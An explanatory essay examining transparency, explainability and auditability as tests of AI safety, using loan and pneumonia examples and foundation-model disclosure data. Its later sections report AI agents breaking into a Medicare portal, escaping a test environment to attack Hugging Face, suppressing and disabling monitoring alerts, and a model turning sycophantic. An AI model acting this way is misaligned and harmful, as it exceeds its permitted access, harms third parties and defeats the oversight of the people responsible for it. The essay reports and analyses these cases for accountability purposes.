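# Transparency, explainability and auditability as tests of AI safety

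## What do transparency, explainability and auditability mean, and how do they differ?

Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI companies present transparency, explainability and auditability as properties of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help people check whether a system is safe. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, testing, use and failures. Explainability is the degree to which people can get an understandable account of why the system produced an output. Auditability is the degree to which independent examiners can assess a system and its developer against a set standard. The terms often appear together in policy documents, and some writers use them interchangeably, but a system can have any one of these properties and largely lack the other two.

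People hope for much the same thing from transparency, explainability and auditability. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, compared how governments, professional bodies and researchers use these terms. In their reconstruction, the common idea is that when an automated system causes harm, people will be able to find out what went wrong and who is accountable. That knowledge may prevent further failures, and the prospect of being held accountable may prevent some from happening at all. The case for all three properties therefore depends on the claim that they help people find faults.

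### Models, systems and checks

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system contains a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that an automatic process called training adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples.

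Take a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications. A very simple model might be

score = (w₁ × income) − (w₂ × existing debts) + (w₃ × years of credit history)

where training has fitted the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to the records of past borrowers. A banker can read this formula and see what each number does. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, may have millions or billions of weights that combine in layer after layer, and as a rule no single one of them stands for debts or for anything else a banker would recognise.

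Besides the model, the system includes the feed that supplies the applicant's credit record, the cut-off score below which the bank refuses a loan, the staff who may override a refusal, and the procedure for appeals. If the bank raises its cut-off from 600 to 680, it will refuse many more applicants, even though the model's weights have not changed. Someone who examines only the model may therefore miss a fault in the system.

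The developer builds the model and may be the bank itself or a firm that sells to banks. An auditor examines the system, the developer or both. Auditors can come from inside or outside the organisation they examine.

A safety check is any procedure that takes a system (or one of its outputs) and returns a verdict of "fault" or "no fault". No check is perfect, and any check can miss a fault or raise a false alarm by reporting a fault that isn't there. Suppose that 100 banks each use a loan model, and 10 of the models are faulty because they score women lower than men with identical finances. A check flags 8 of the 10 faulty models, so its detection rate is 80%. It also flags 9 of the 90 sound models, which is a false alarm rate of 10%.

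A bank whose model passes will want to know what the pass is worth. Of the 83 models that pass, 2 have the fault, so the chance of a fault has fallen from 10% to about 2.4%. In general, if p is the share of models with the fault, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

P(fault, given a pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When d equals f, the formula reduces to p, so a check that flags faulty and sound models equally often gives no information about whether a model is faulty, however long the check takes or however detailed its report. A high detection rate is not enough on its own, because a check that flags every model detects 100% of the faults but doesn't help anyone choose between models.

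Transparency, explainability and auditability give people material to check, but none of the three is itself a check in this sense. The detection rate belongs to the person who reads a published document looking for faults, the applicant who reads an explanation or the auditor who goes through the logs.

### One bank, three ways

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) distinguish the terms most sharply in *Can AI be Auditable?*, and complain that people often conflate the three. They define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making processes and context of use. Explainability means making those decision-making processes visible and understandable to people, often in real time. An audit is a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation against standards set in advance, and auditability is whatever makes such an evaluation possible: documentation,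 data that an outsider can trace, and access to logs. Three versions of the loan model show how a system can have some of these properties without the others.

In one version, the bank's model is transparent but almost impossible to explain. It is a neural network with 50 million weights, which the bank publishes on its website with the program that runs them, a description of the training data and the results of its own tests. Anyone can download the model, enter an applicant's details and get exactly the score the bank got. But nobody, including the bank's engineers, can say why one applicant scored 590 and another 640.

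The bank has released information to everyone at once. Williams and colleagues class transparency as a "push" requirement, meaning that the operator publishes information from the start without waiting for someone to ask. The intended benefits are fairly modest. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of a set of principles for governments and companies, is meant to help people know when they are dealing with an AI system and understand enough about how it works to make informed choices, for example as consumers. The bank's disclosure also covers only the model. The weights contain no information about other parts of the system, including the cut-off, the overrides and what happened to past applicants.

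In another version, the bank keeps its model private but sends every refused applicant a clear letter. The bank might explain that it refused the loan mainly because the applicant had only fourteen months of credit history, and that it would have approved the loan with three years. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, and most people would find it easy to follow. But the bank keeps no logs. It deletes the application data after sending the letter and doesn't record which version of the model it used.

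The applicant now understands the decision, or feels that they do. For the OECD, the purpose of that understanding is to let people harmed by an outcome challenge it. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI about this link, and describe explanation as what equips a person to contest a decision. The applicant can write back to say that the fourteen months are a mistake and the true figure is four years. But the applicant cannot show that the fourteen months were never the real reason. Testing that would require comparing the letter with a record of what the model computed, and no such record exists.

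In the last version, the bank publishes nothing and explains nothing, but it logs each application's inputs, model version, score, cut-off, decision and any override, and later records whether the borrower repaid. It opens the logs to an outside auditor under a confidentiality agreement and lets the auditor submit test applications. The bank and the auditor have agreed in advance on a standard that changing only the applicant's sex may alter the decision in no more than 1% of cases. The auditor submits 2,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for sex, and the decision differs in 120 pairs, or 6%. The auditor reports a breach of the standard without knowing which of the model's weights produced it.

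Verma and colleagues say that auditability in this sense holds "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". The auditor gives a judgement to whoever has reason to rely on it, such as a regulator, a court, the bank's board or its customers. The audit is meant to keep developers and operators answerable, and to allow for a remedy where the public has neither information nor explanations.

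This independence has limits, and Verma and colleagues do not quite settle where they lie. In the same passage, they call transparency and explainability critical contributions to an effective audit, and they later list the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing. The two positions are consistent if we distinguish information given to the public from information given to the auditor. The third bank, for example, gives its auditor information that it withholds from the public. An audit needs some information, but that information need not be published or explain the model's inner workings.

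Auditability also comes in degrees. Verma and colleagues present COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, as a failure of auditability because its maker keeps the formula secret. They also cite it as a successful audit, since journalists at ProPublica analysed its outcomes in 2016 and reported racial bias. Both descriptions can be right, because outsiders could compare the scores with what defendants went on to do but could not examine how the program arrived at them. Auditors' access can range from sending inputs and reading outputs to inspecting the weights and questioning the staff, and "auditable" may refer to any level of access in that range.

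### Where the official wordings part ways

Few official documents distinguish between these terms as Verma and colleagues do. Besides the OECD's principles, the most influential texts are the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* lists seven characteristics that a trustworthy system should have. The texts put the same terms under different headings.

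| | Explainability | Traceability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Part of transparency | Part of transparency | Part of accountability |
| OECD | Shares a principle with transparency, with its own definition | Part of accountability | No principle of its own |
| NIST | Separate from transparency, paired with interpretability | No heading; the provenance of training data helps both transparency and accountability | Not among the seven characteristics |
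| Verma and colleagues | Separate from transparency | A condition of auditability | A separate property |

Traceability, the term in the middle column, is the ability to follow a system's data, development and decisions back through records. It matters for all three properties, which is probably why it isn't consistently placed under any one of them. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance that restates the EU group's requirements, says that traceability helps with both auditing and explaining. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* asks for traceable datasets, processes and decisions so that someone can analyse the outputs and respond to inquiries. In the loan example, logs provide traceability, and the bank with the clear letters has no logs.

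How these terms are grouped changes whether a real system counts as transparent. Under Verma and colleagues' definition, the bank that published its model's weights has a transparent model. The EU group would call it partly transparent at best, because the group's notion of transparency has three components, traceability, explainability and "communication" (telling people that they are dealing with a machine and what it can and cannot do), and the bank fails on explainability. The OECD does not generally expect disclosure of source code or datasets, which may be trade secrets and may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. It asks for meaningful information in plain language, so it would probably find a file of 50 million numbers inadequate too.

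Other bodies have asked for what the OECD leaves out. Williams and colleagues found that the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles from 2018, includes access to source code under transparency, and that the European Parliament wanted transparency of code, data and automated decision-making. They also quote a legal and technical argument by Joshua Kroll and co-authors that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. It may be unnecessary because there are other technical ways to show this, and insufficient because the code can be too hard to analyse. The published weights seem to be a clear example of material that is too hard to analyse.

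As Schmude and colleagues summarise it, the EU group's scheme requires other measures, such as traceability and auditability, when technical reasons prevent anyone from explaining a model's output. On this view, auditability is partly a substitute for explanation. The opaque bank with good logs would then have a defence that the bank with published weights lacks, even though the second bank lets outsiders see far more.

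NIST distinguishes the terms differently again, by the question each can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the result means for the user. For a refused loan, the "what" might be that version 3 of the model scored the application at 590 on 4 May, below the cut-off of 600. The "how" would describe the mechanism that turned the inputs into 590. The "why" would be that a short credit history gives the bank little evidence of repayment, a reason the applicant can act on.

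Not everyone uses that distinction between "how" and "why". Williams and colleagues report a broad and a narrow use of "interpretability". In the broad sense, it is the ability to understand whatever information transparency has provided. In the narrow sense, it is the ability to follow cause and effect inside the model itself, which some models allow by construction. These include linear models, in which a given change in an input always moves the output by the same amount, models in which the output always moves in one direction as an input rises, and models with few inputs and few interactions among them. The formula with three weights meets all of these conditions, but the neural network meets none, so its outputs can only be explained post hoc, by a separate method applied after the fact.

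Some sources treat interpretability as part of transparency. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, teaching material from the British AI research institute, counts it as one half of transparent AI. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) makes interpretability and explainability the two critical components of transparency, and calls a system transparent if people without a technical background can access and understand its internal mechanisms and decision processes. Its definition of explainability requires only reasons that experts in the relevant field can follow. This makes transparency the most demanding of the terms, whereas Williams and colleagues treat it as the most basic. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) collected seven definitions of transparency from different fields, including one about privacy notices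 and another about whether scientists can reproduce a result.

NIST has changed its definition of transparency. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether a system provides enough output to evaluate compliance, which sounds much like auditability. Two years later, it defined transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. The wording may change again because NIST is revising the whole framework, although the White House's instructions to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change don't bear directly on these definitions.

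The research literature shows no sign of converging either. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds some authors separating interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably, often relying on intuitions from their own discipline. Schmude and colleagues make a similar complaint about law, design and computer science. In their account of the EU guidelines, for example, "global" explainability covers the organisation's processes, its design choices and its reasons for deploying the system. A computer scientist would normally expect a global explanation to describe the model's overall behaviour, so a computer scientist and someone following the guidelines could both agree to provide one and then produce entirely different documents. A legal duty of "transparency" can likewise require a short notice or a reasoned explanation, depending on whose usage the drafters had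 in mind.

The way Verma and colleagues separate the terms is the most useful for finding faults, because information, understanding and an outsider's judgement reach different people and can fail independently, as they do in the three banks. If a definition combines two of them, readers can't tell which one is missing.

### What has to be true before a property supports safety

The official texts treat safety as separate from transparency, explainability and auditability. The OECD has a different principle for robustness, security and safety. NIST lists "safe" as its own characteristic and takes the definition from an international standard: under defined conditions, the system should not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. NIST also lists fairness separately, so the bias in the loan example would count there as a failure of fairness first. But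 NIST says that clear information for those who deploy a system improves safe operation, and that engineers can debug and monitor explainable systems more easily. It also says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

Concluding that a system is safe because it is transparent, explainable or auditable therefore requires a further premise, and each property requires a different one.

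Transparency depends on the information being true and complete. Mei and colleagues include both conditions in their ideal of honest disclosure, which has to be true, as comprehensive as necessary and free of any intent to deceive. A true report can still mislead if it is incomplete. Suppose the bank accurately reports that its model predicts repayment correctly for 94% of applicants. Applicants under 25 make up 5% of the total, and the model is right for only 60% of them. Their higher error rate barely changes the overall figure, so a reader of the bank's report would have no reason to suspect it. NIST suggests that developers may break down accuracy by segments of the data, which could reveal this kind of gap, but a reader can only notice that a segment is missing by already having some idea of where to look.

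Williams and colleagues argue that transparency is not enough unless someone can understand what the developer has disclosed. A bank could publish test results that reveal a fault, with the 60% figure in an appendix. If no competent person reads the appendix, the system is fully transparent but the fault remains.

Explainability depends on the explanation being faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually caused the output. Wiley Connect's *Can AI Explain Itself?*, a law firm's note on NIST's proposed principles for explainable AI, lists this requirement as "accuracy", which means that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system generated its output. Mei and colleagues cite a more practical test from the research literature, in which an explanation is unfaithful if it does not match the decision, or if two explanations differ for similar inputs and outputs.

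The practical test is weaker than the definition. Suppose the model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, and people in the disfavoured postcodes also tend to have short credit histories. Every letter gives the short history as the reason. The letters match the refusals, and similar applicants get similar letters, so neither condition for unfaithfulness applies, even though the model refused these applicants because of their postcodes. In a loan case that Mei and colleagues discuss, the discrimination is obvious if the explanation shows that the decision rested on a protected characteristic, while poor credit history looks like a sound reason that the applicant can accept. An unfaithful explanation could hide the discrimination behind such a reason. Mei and colleagues worry that explanations without a causal basis could win trust for a system that does not deserve it.

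Faithfulness also conflicts with simplicity. The OECD wants explanations that are easy to understand, and under NIST's principles some audiences should get a simple account that covers the critical points and leaves out the nuances. The fault might be in what the bank leaves out. Even a faithful letter describes only one decision about one applicant. To conclude that the model treats applicants properly in general, one must also assume that the decisions people have examined resemble those they haven't.

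Auditability needs the longest chain of premises. It is only a capacity, so somebody has to carry out the audit, and the audit has to look in the right place. The auditor who submitted 2,000 pairs of applications was looking for discrimination by sex and found it, but the same test would have missed discrimination by postcode. The type of audit also matters. Verma and colleagues adopt a distinction between narrow audits, which test a system's outputs for different inputs, and broad audits, which examine how the organisation behind the system governs its work. A narrow audit of the bank might miss that staff override refusals for their friends, while a broad audit might confirm that the bank has a risk committee and complete documentation without anyone submitting a test application.

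An audit checks a system against a standard that people have to agree on. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who calls an audit "an active process of making things auditable", in which the parties negotiate what will count as legitimate knowledge. The bank and its auditor agreed on a 1% limit for differences by sex. If they had agreed on 10%, the audit would have reported no problem with the same 120 pairs.

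Finally, someone has to act on the finding. An auditor's report doesn't change the model's weights, so if the bank ignores it, women will keep losing loans. Verma and colleagues also point out that when external auditors examine a system only after its release, harm can spread before it is remedied.

An audit leads to a correction only if several steps all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that an audit takes place, a 50% chance that it covers the area where the fault lies, an 80% chance that it detects a fault there, and a 70% chance that somebody corrects the fault, with each figure assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance that the audit leads to a correction is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 25%. The 80% detection rate describes the auditor's skill at one step, and is about three times the chance that applicants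 are protected by a correction.

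## What can published information show about a system's safety?

Anyone can check a published document without the developer's permission, so disclosure offers the easiest way to look for faults. But the developer usually writes the document and decides what to leave out. What a reader can learn therefore depends on how much developers publish and whether outsiders can test any of it.

### What developers publish

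Most disclosure about AI systems comes in six kinds of document. The datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and co-authors proposed in 2018, describes a dataset: what it contains, why and how its creators collected it, how they cleaned it, and which uses it suits. A datasheet for the bank's loan records might show that only 5% of past borrowers were under 25, and a careful reader would ask how well the model scores young applicants. Margaret Mitchell and co-authors proposed the model card in 2019. It is a short description of a trained model that covers what the model is for, how it performed in tests (preferably with separate results for different groups of people) and where it is likely to fail. The 60% accuracy of the bank's model for applicants under 25 would belong there.

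Developers of large language models, the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT, often publish a longer system card, which covers a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. It might report how often the model refused requests for help with a cyberattack, or whether testers thought the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Companies use the names loosely, and one company's model card may contain more information than another's system card.

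A safety framework sets out what the developer will do if its models become dangerous. It usually contains risk thresholds, the levels of capability at which the developer promises to add safeguards or hold back a release. In a risk report, the developer compares its current models with those thresholds and argues that the remaining risk is or isn't acceptable. An incident report describes something that has gone wrong.

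These documents differ in which faults they can reveal. A framework consists of promises, so a reader may notice that a promise is vague but can't find faults in a model this way. An incident report describes a fault that somebody has already found, and mainly helps outsiders protect themselves and look for similar faults elsewhere. Only the datasheet, the model card, the system card and the risk report could show a reader a fault that the developer has missed.

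### How much they disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured three times how much developers disclose about their foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build products. They created *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to bring data to a debate they thought was muddled and to push developers to share more.

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions called indicators. One is whether the developer discloses how much computing power it used in the final training run. A developer gets one point for each disclosure that meets a written standard, so scores run from 0 to 100. Two researchers score every answer independently and settle their disagreements by discussion. The developer then sees its score and can contest it or disclose more. In the latest edition, this last stage raised the average score by almost 10 points.

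| Edition | Developers scored | Who gathered the information | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 12 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Developers | 58 | 33 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Developers for 7 companies, researchers for 6 | 41 | 14 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies disclosed the least about their training data. On average, companies earned 15% of the points for disclosing basic properties of their data, such as size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. They also disclosed little about how people use their models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' reach and impact (29%). They disclosed much more about usage policies and release procedures (69% each). Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and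 that companies see computing power as a competitive advantage.

The companies scored 32% for what they disclose about risks, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to check safety by reading what they publish. Only four of the 13 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published the results of pre-release risk tests when they released their models, while 12 published tests of what their models can do. A good capability result helps to sell a model, as Wan and colleagues note, but a bad risk result could be used in a lawsuit against the company.

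The three editions of the index measure different things, so their averages do not reliably show a rise and then a collapse in transparency. In 2023 researchers searched the internet for information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) changed the method in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* by asking developers to submit reports, which could include facts they had never made public. Developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators this way. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the 2024 average would have been about 41 without them, and most of the apparent improvement came from asking developers for reports.

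The 2025 edition kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 and revised the other 36, often to make them stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it trained for. The companies and models assessed also changed. Six of the 13 companies in 2025 submitted no report, and the reports that researchers compiled for them scored about half as much as those companies wrote themselves. The gap reflects both the secrecy of those six companies and the researchers' inability to find some information by searching.

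Still, some of the decline is real. OpenAI named the supplier of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). These withdrawn facts are better evidence than the averages, because they don't depend on how anyone worded the questions. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven lost points. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

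A high score on the index doesn't mean that a system is safe, or even that the disclosures are true. IBM earned its point for risk evaluation partly by publishing scores for one of its Granite models on a test of harmful behaviour, where higher is better. The model scored 0.81 for not leaking personal information. IBM would have earned the same point if the model had scored 0.30, because the point depends only on whether the company tested for risks and published the results. Companies can even earn points by explaining that they lack certain information and naming the supplier that has it. The researchers set out to measure disclosure and do not compare the scores with faults found later, so the index has no known detection rate.

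### Which claims an outsider can check

Several of the 2025 indicators concern whether a reader can test what a company has published. The table below lists five claims that a system card might make. The right-hand column shows how many of the 13 companies disclosed what an outsider would need to check that kind of claim.

| Claim in the system card | What an outsider needs | Companies |
|---|---|---|
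| The model answers 90% of a set of science questions correctly | The code and prompts for the capability tests | 2 |
| The model did not learn the answers in training | The overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| The model refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons | The code and prompts for the risk tests | 1 |
| A new safeguard halves the number of harmful answers | The code and prompts for the safeguard tests | 0 |
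| Outside experts examined the risks | The names of the experts' organisations | 5 |

If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, and a score of 90% would be weak evidence of how it handles new questions. No company published enough information for a reader to rule this out.

An outsider who can use the model can test it without the developer's code. For example, they can write 200 requests for help with weapons, send them to the released model and count the refusals. If the model refuses 120, the 98% looks doubtful, although the developer may reply that its own requests were different. The developer may also have changed the model since writing the card. Six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no procedure for numbering and retiring versions, so an outsider may struggle to show that the model they tested is the one the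 card describes.

Readers can't check other claims with only the document and the public product. A developer may report how a model behaved before engineers added safeguards, but outsiders can't use that version, or models that the company runs only internally. They also can't check the judgement that a model falls just short of a risk threshold, which may depend on unpublished interviews with experts. In a passage of the GPT-4 system card that Wan and colleagues reproduce, OpenAI described how it enforced its rules and wrote, "Our reviewers ensure that our classifiers are correctly blocking violative content". (A classifier here is a program that sorts requests into allowed and forbidden.) A user might notice a suspended account, but readers can't check whether the reviewers do ensure this or how many harmful requests still get through. The corresponding text for o3, a later OpenAI model,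 is much thinner, so it gives readers fewer claims to check or take on trust.

### Late and missing reports

Readers can't check safety information that a company hasn't published. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes two such cases from 2025. Companies including Google had promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports for all significant new public models. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about its safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro during those weeks, and nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities. Some people defended Google's delay because the promise set no deadline, which may be a correct reading of the promise.

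A missing report is good evidence about whether a company keeps its promises but weak evidence of a fault, since a company can run every test and publish none of the results. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 companies that had made commitments to the White House, including one to protect their models' weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they were keeping that commitment. The reviewers needed no special access to establish this, because they only had to check what the companies had published.

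People at risk from an incident may not know that there is anything to look for. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs one incident from government emails and text messages. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

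OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through what the company described as billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

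Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The dates suggest the delay had more than one cause. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, which points to poor monitoring. At least 29 more passed before it told the agency, although it already had the information. The government added its own delay, and Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

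OpenAI's email also shows that a recipient may be able to check some claims in a disclosure more easily than others. OpenAI wrote that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. Services Australia's security staff, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them, confirmed the vulnerability within five days. OpenAI also wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. This was harder to check because the agency could look for traces on its own server but did not have OpenAI's record of what the agent had done. The Australian public could check neither claim, and much of the timeline came out only in November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of documents at a senator's request.

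### Disclosure as evidence in court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The case centres on an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

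Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of agents escaping while assuring people that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that nobody knows the true extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

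OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since July, and had published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the 80 incidents in which Bonta says OpenAI lost control of its agents are cases that OpenAI itself reported to his office, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

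Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Wan and colleagues had already given fear of lawsuits as a reason companies disclose so little about risks. But if courts punish false assurances, readers will have more reason to believe the ones companies do make. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether a company that stays silent is any safer from a lawsuit than one that reports its failures.

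### What readers have found

The main argument for publishing safety information is that outside experts will notice mistakes that even well-meaning developers make. Transformer gives one example. An independent analyst read OpenAI's published account of its tests of whether o1-preview, a 2024 model, could help with biological weapons. OpenAI had used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for the real task. The analyst could not tell from these tests whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either.

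This finding is useful, and it was possible only because OpenAI had described the tests. But the analyst found a weakness in the test and did not learn whether the model was dangerous. In Transformer's other example, OpenAI's tests failed to catch an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Transformer suggests that outside experts might have spotted the mistake. That is possible, but one real case and one conjecture are weak evidence that readers regularly catch what developers miss.

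Readers are better placed to catch contradictions, and the index itself provides an example. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's 2025 score as 43 in one passage and 46 in another, and Meta's as 28 and 31. They also state that the US companies other than IBM averaged 36.5. The other six companies in that group scored 215 points in total. With 46 and 31, the average for all eight is exactly 36.5, while 43 and 28 would give 35.75, so the higher figures are almost certainly right. Readers can spot the error and work out the correct scores only because the researchers published enough numbers to compare the scores and recompute the average.

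Selective reporting is much harder to catch, because the numbers in an incomplete report can all be true and consistent with one another. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings, the precise conditions of a test, or whether its results hold more generally. They add that many of the missing details are rightly confidential, and that it takes an expert to interpret them.

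Developers argue for keeping some information secret. Anthropic's entry in the 2025 index cites the protection of competitive advantage and intellectual property as its reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. Some information should be kept from the public. Even Transformer, which wants far more disclosure, says that news of a model's ability to explain new routes to biological weapons should go at once to biosecurity experts and officials, who can act on it without the details being published.

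Still, confidentiality can't explain every gap. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their weights from theft, though one might expect them to keep this secret. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, including an estimated cost of $10 million. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may insist on such details, and the developers of the largest models probably have more to lose by disclosing them. But a company that declines to name the outside firms that tested its model for risks is protecting no obvious trade secret.

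Neither side thinks that companies' own reports are enough. Transformer quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, who complains that AI companies grade their own homework. Brundage and colleagues make almost the same comparison, and propose letting independent experts see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in this proposal, but their description of what company reports lack could still be right.

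OpenAI's own arrangements suggest how much its published information leaves out. In November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of the material its own researchers use. Depending on the assessment, this includes saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine models, including some that OpenAI has not released, and records of the behaviour OpenAI flagged and how it intervened. Apollo will try to judge whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, neither of which a reader could determine from a system card.

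## Do explanations of single decisions reveal dangerous errors?

A system card describes how a model behaves across many tests, but an applicant refused by a bank wants to know the reason for one decision. The bank can read that reason off a simple model, but needs a post hoc explanation for an opaque one. In both cases, an explanation that looks wrong can also be the first sign of a fault in the model.

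### Models that people can read

The loan formula with three weights is a readable model, and so is a short list of rules. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of such a list, which an algorithm learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Anyone can see why the list flagged a particular defendant, and can object that it treats young men differently from young women.

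A generalised additive model allows more complicated patterns and is still readable:

risk = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Each f is a curve fitted to the data during training. The model adds up the heights of the curves, so a doctor can inspect each curve separately. If every curve is a straight line, the model has the same form as the loan formula.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how readable models exposed a dangerous error. In the mid-1990s, a US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate, rule-based method learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals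 usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send patients with asthma home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

A standard accuracy test would probably not have caught this. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that rated asthma patients as low risk would have scored well.

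The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers went ahead with simpler models that doctors could inspect.

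Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on records of 14,199 of these patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model again rated asthma as lowering the risk, and the researchers could correct this by deleting or redrawing the asthma term. They already knew about the asthma problem, so finding it again was a weak test. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain are better evidence. The model rated both as lowering the risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve revealed that the recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, either because nobody had measured it or because staff had assumed it was normal.

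Readable models lost little accuracy in this study. Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best readable model, which also included a few terms for pairs of features, scored 0.858, and the best opaque model in the study scored 0.849.

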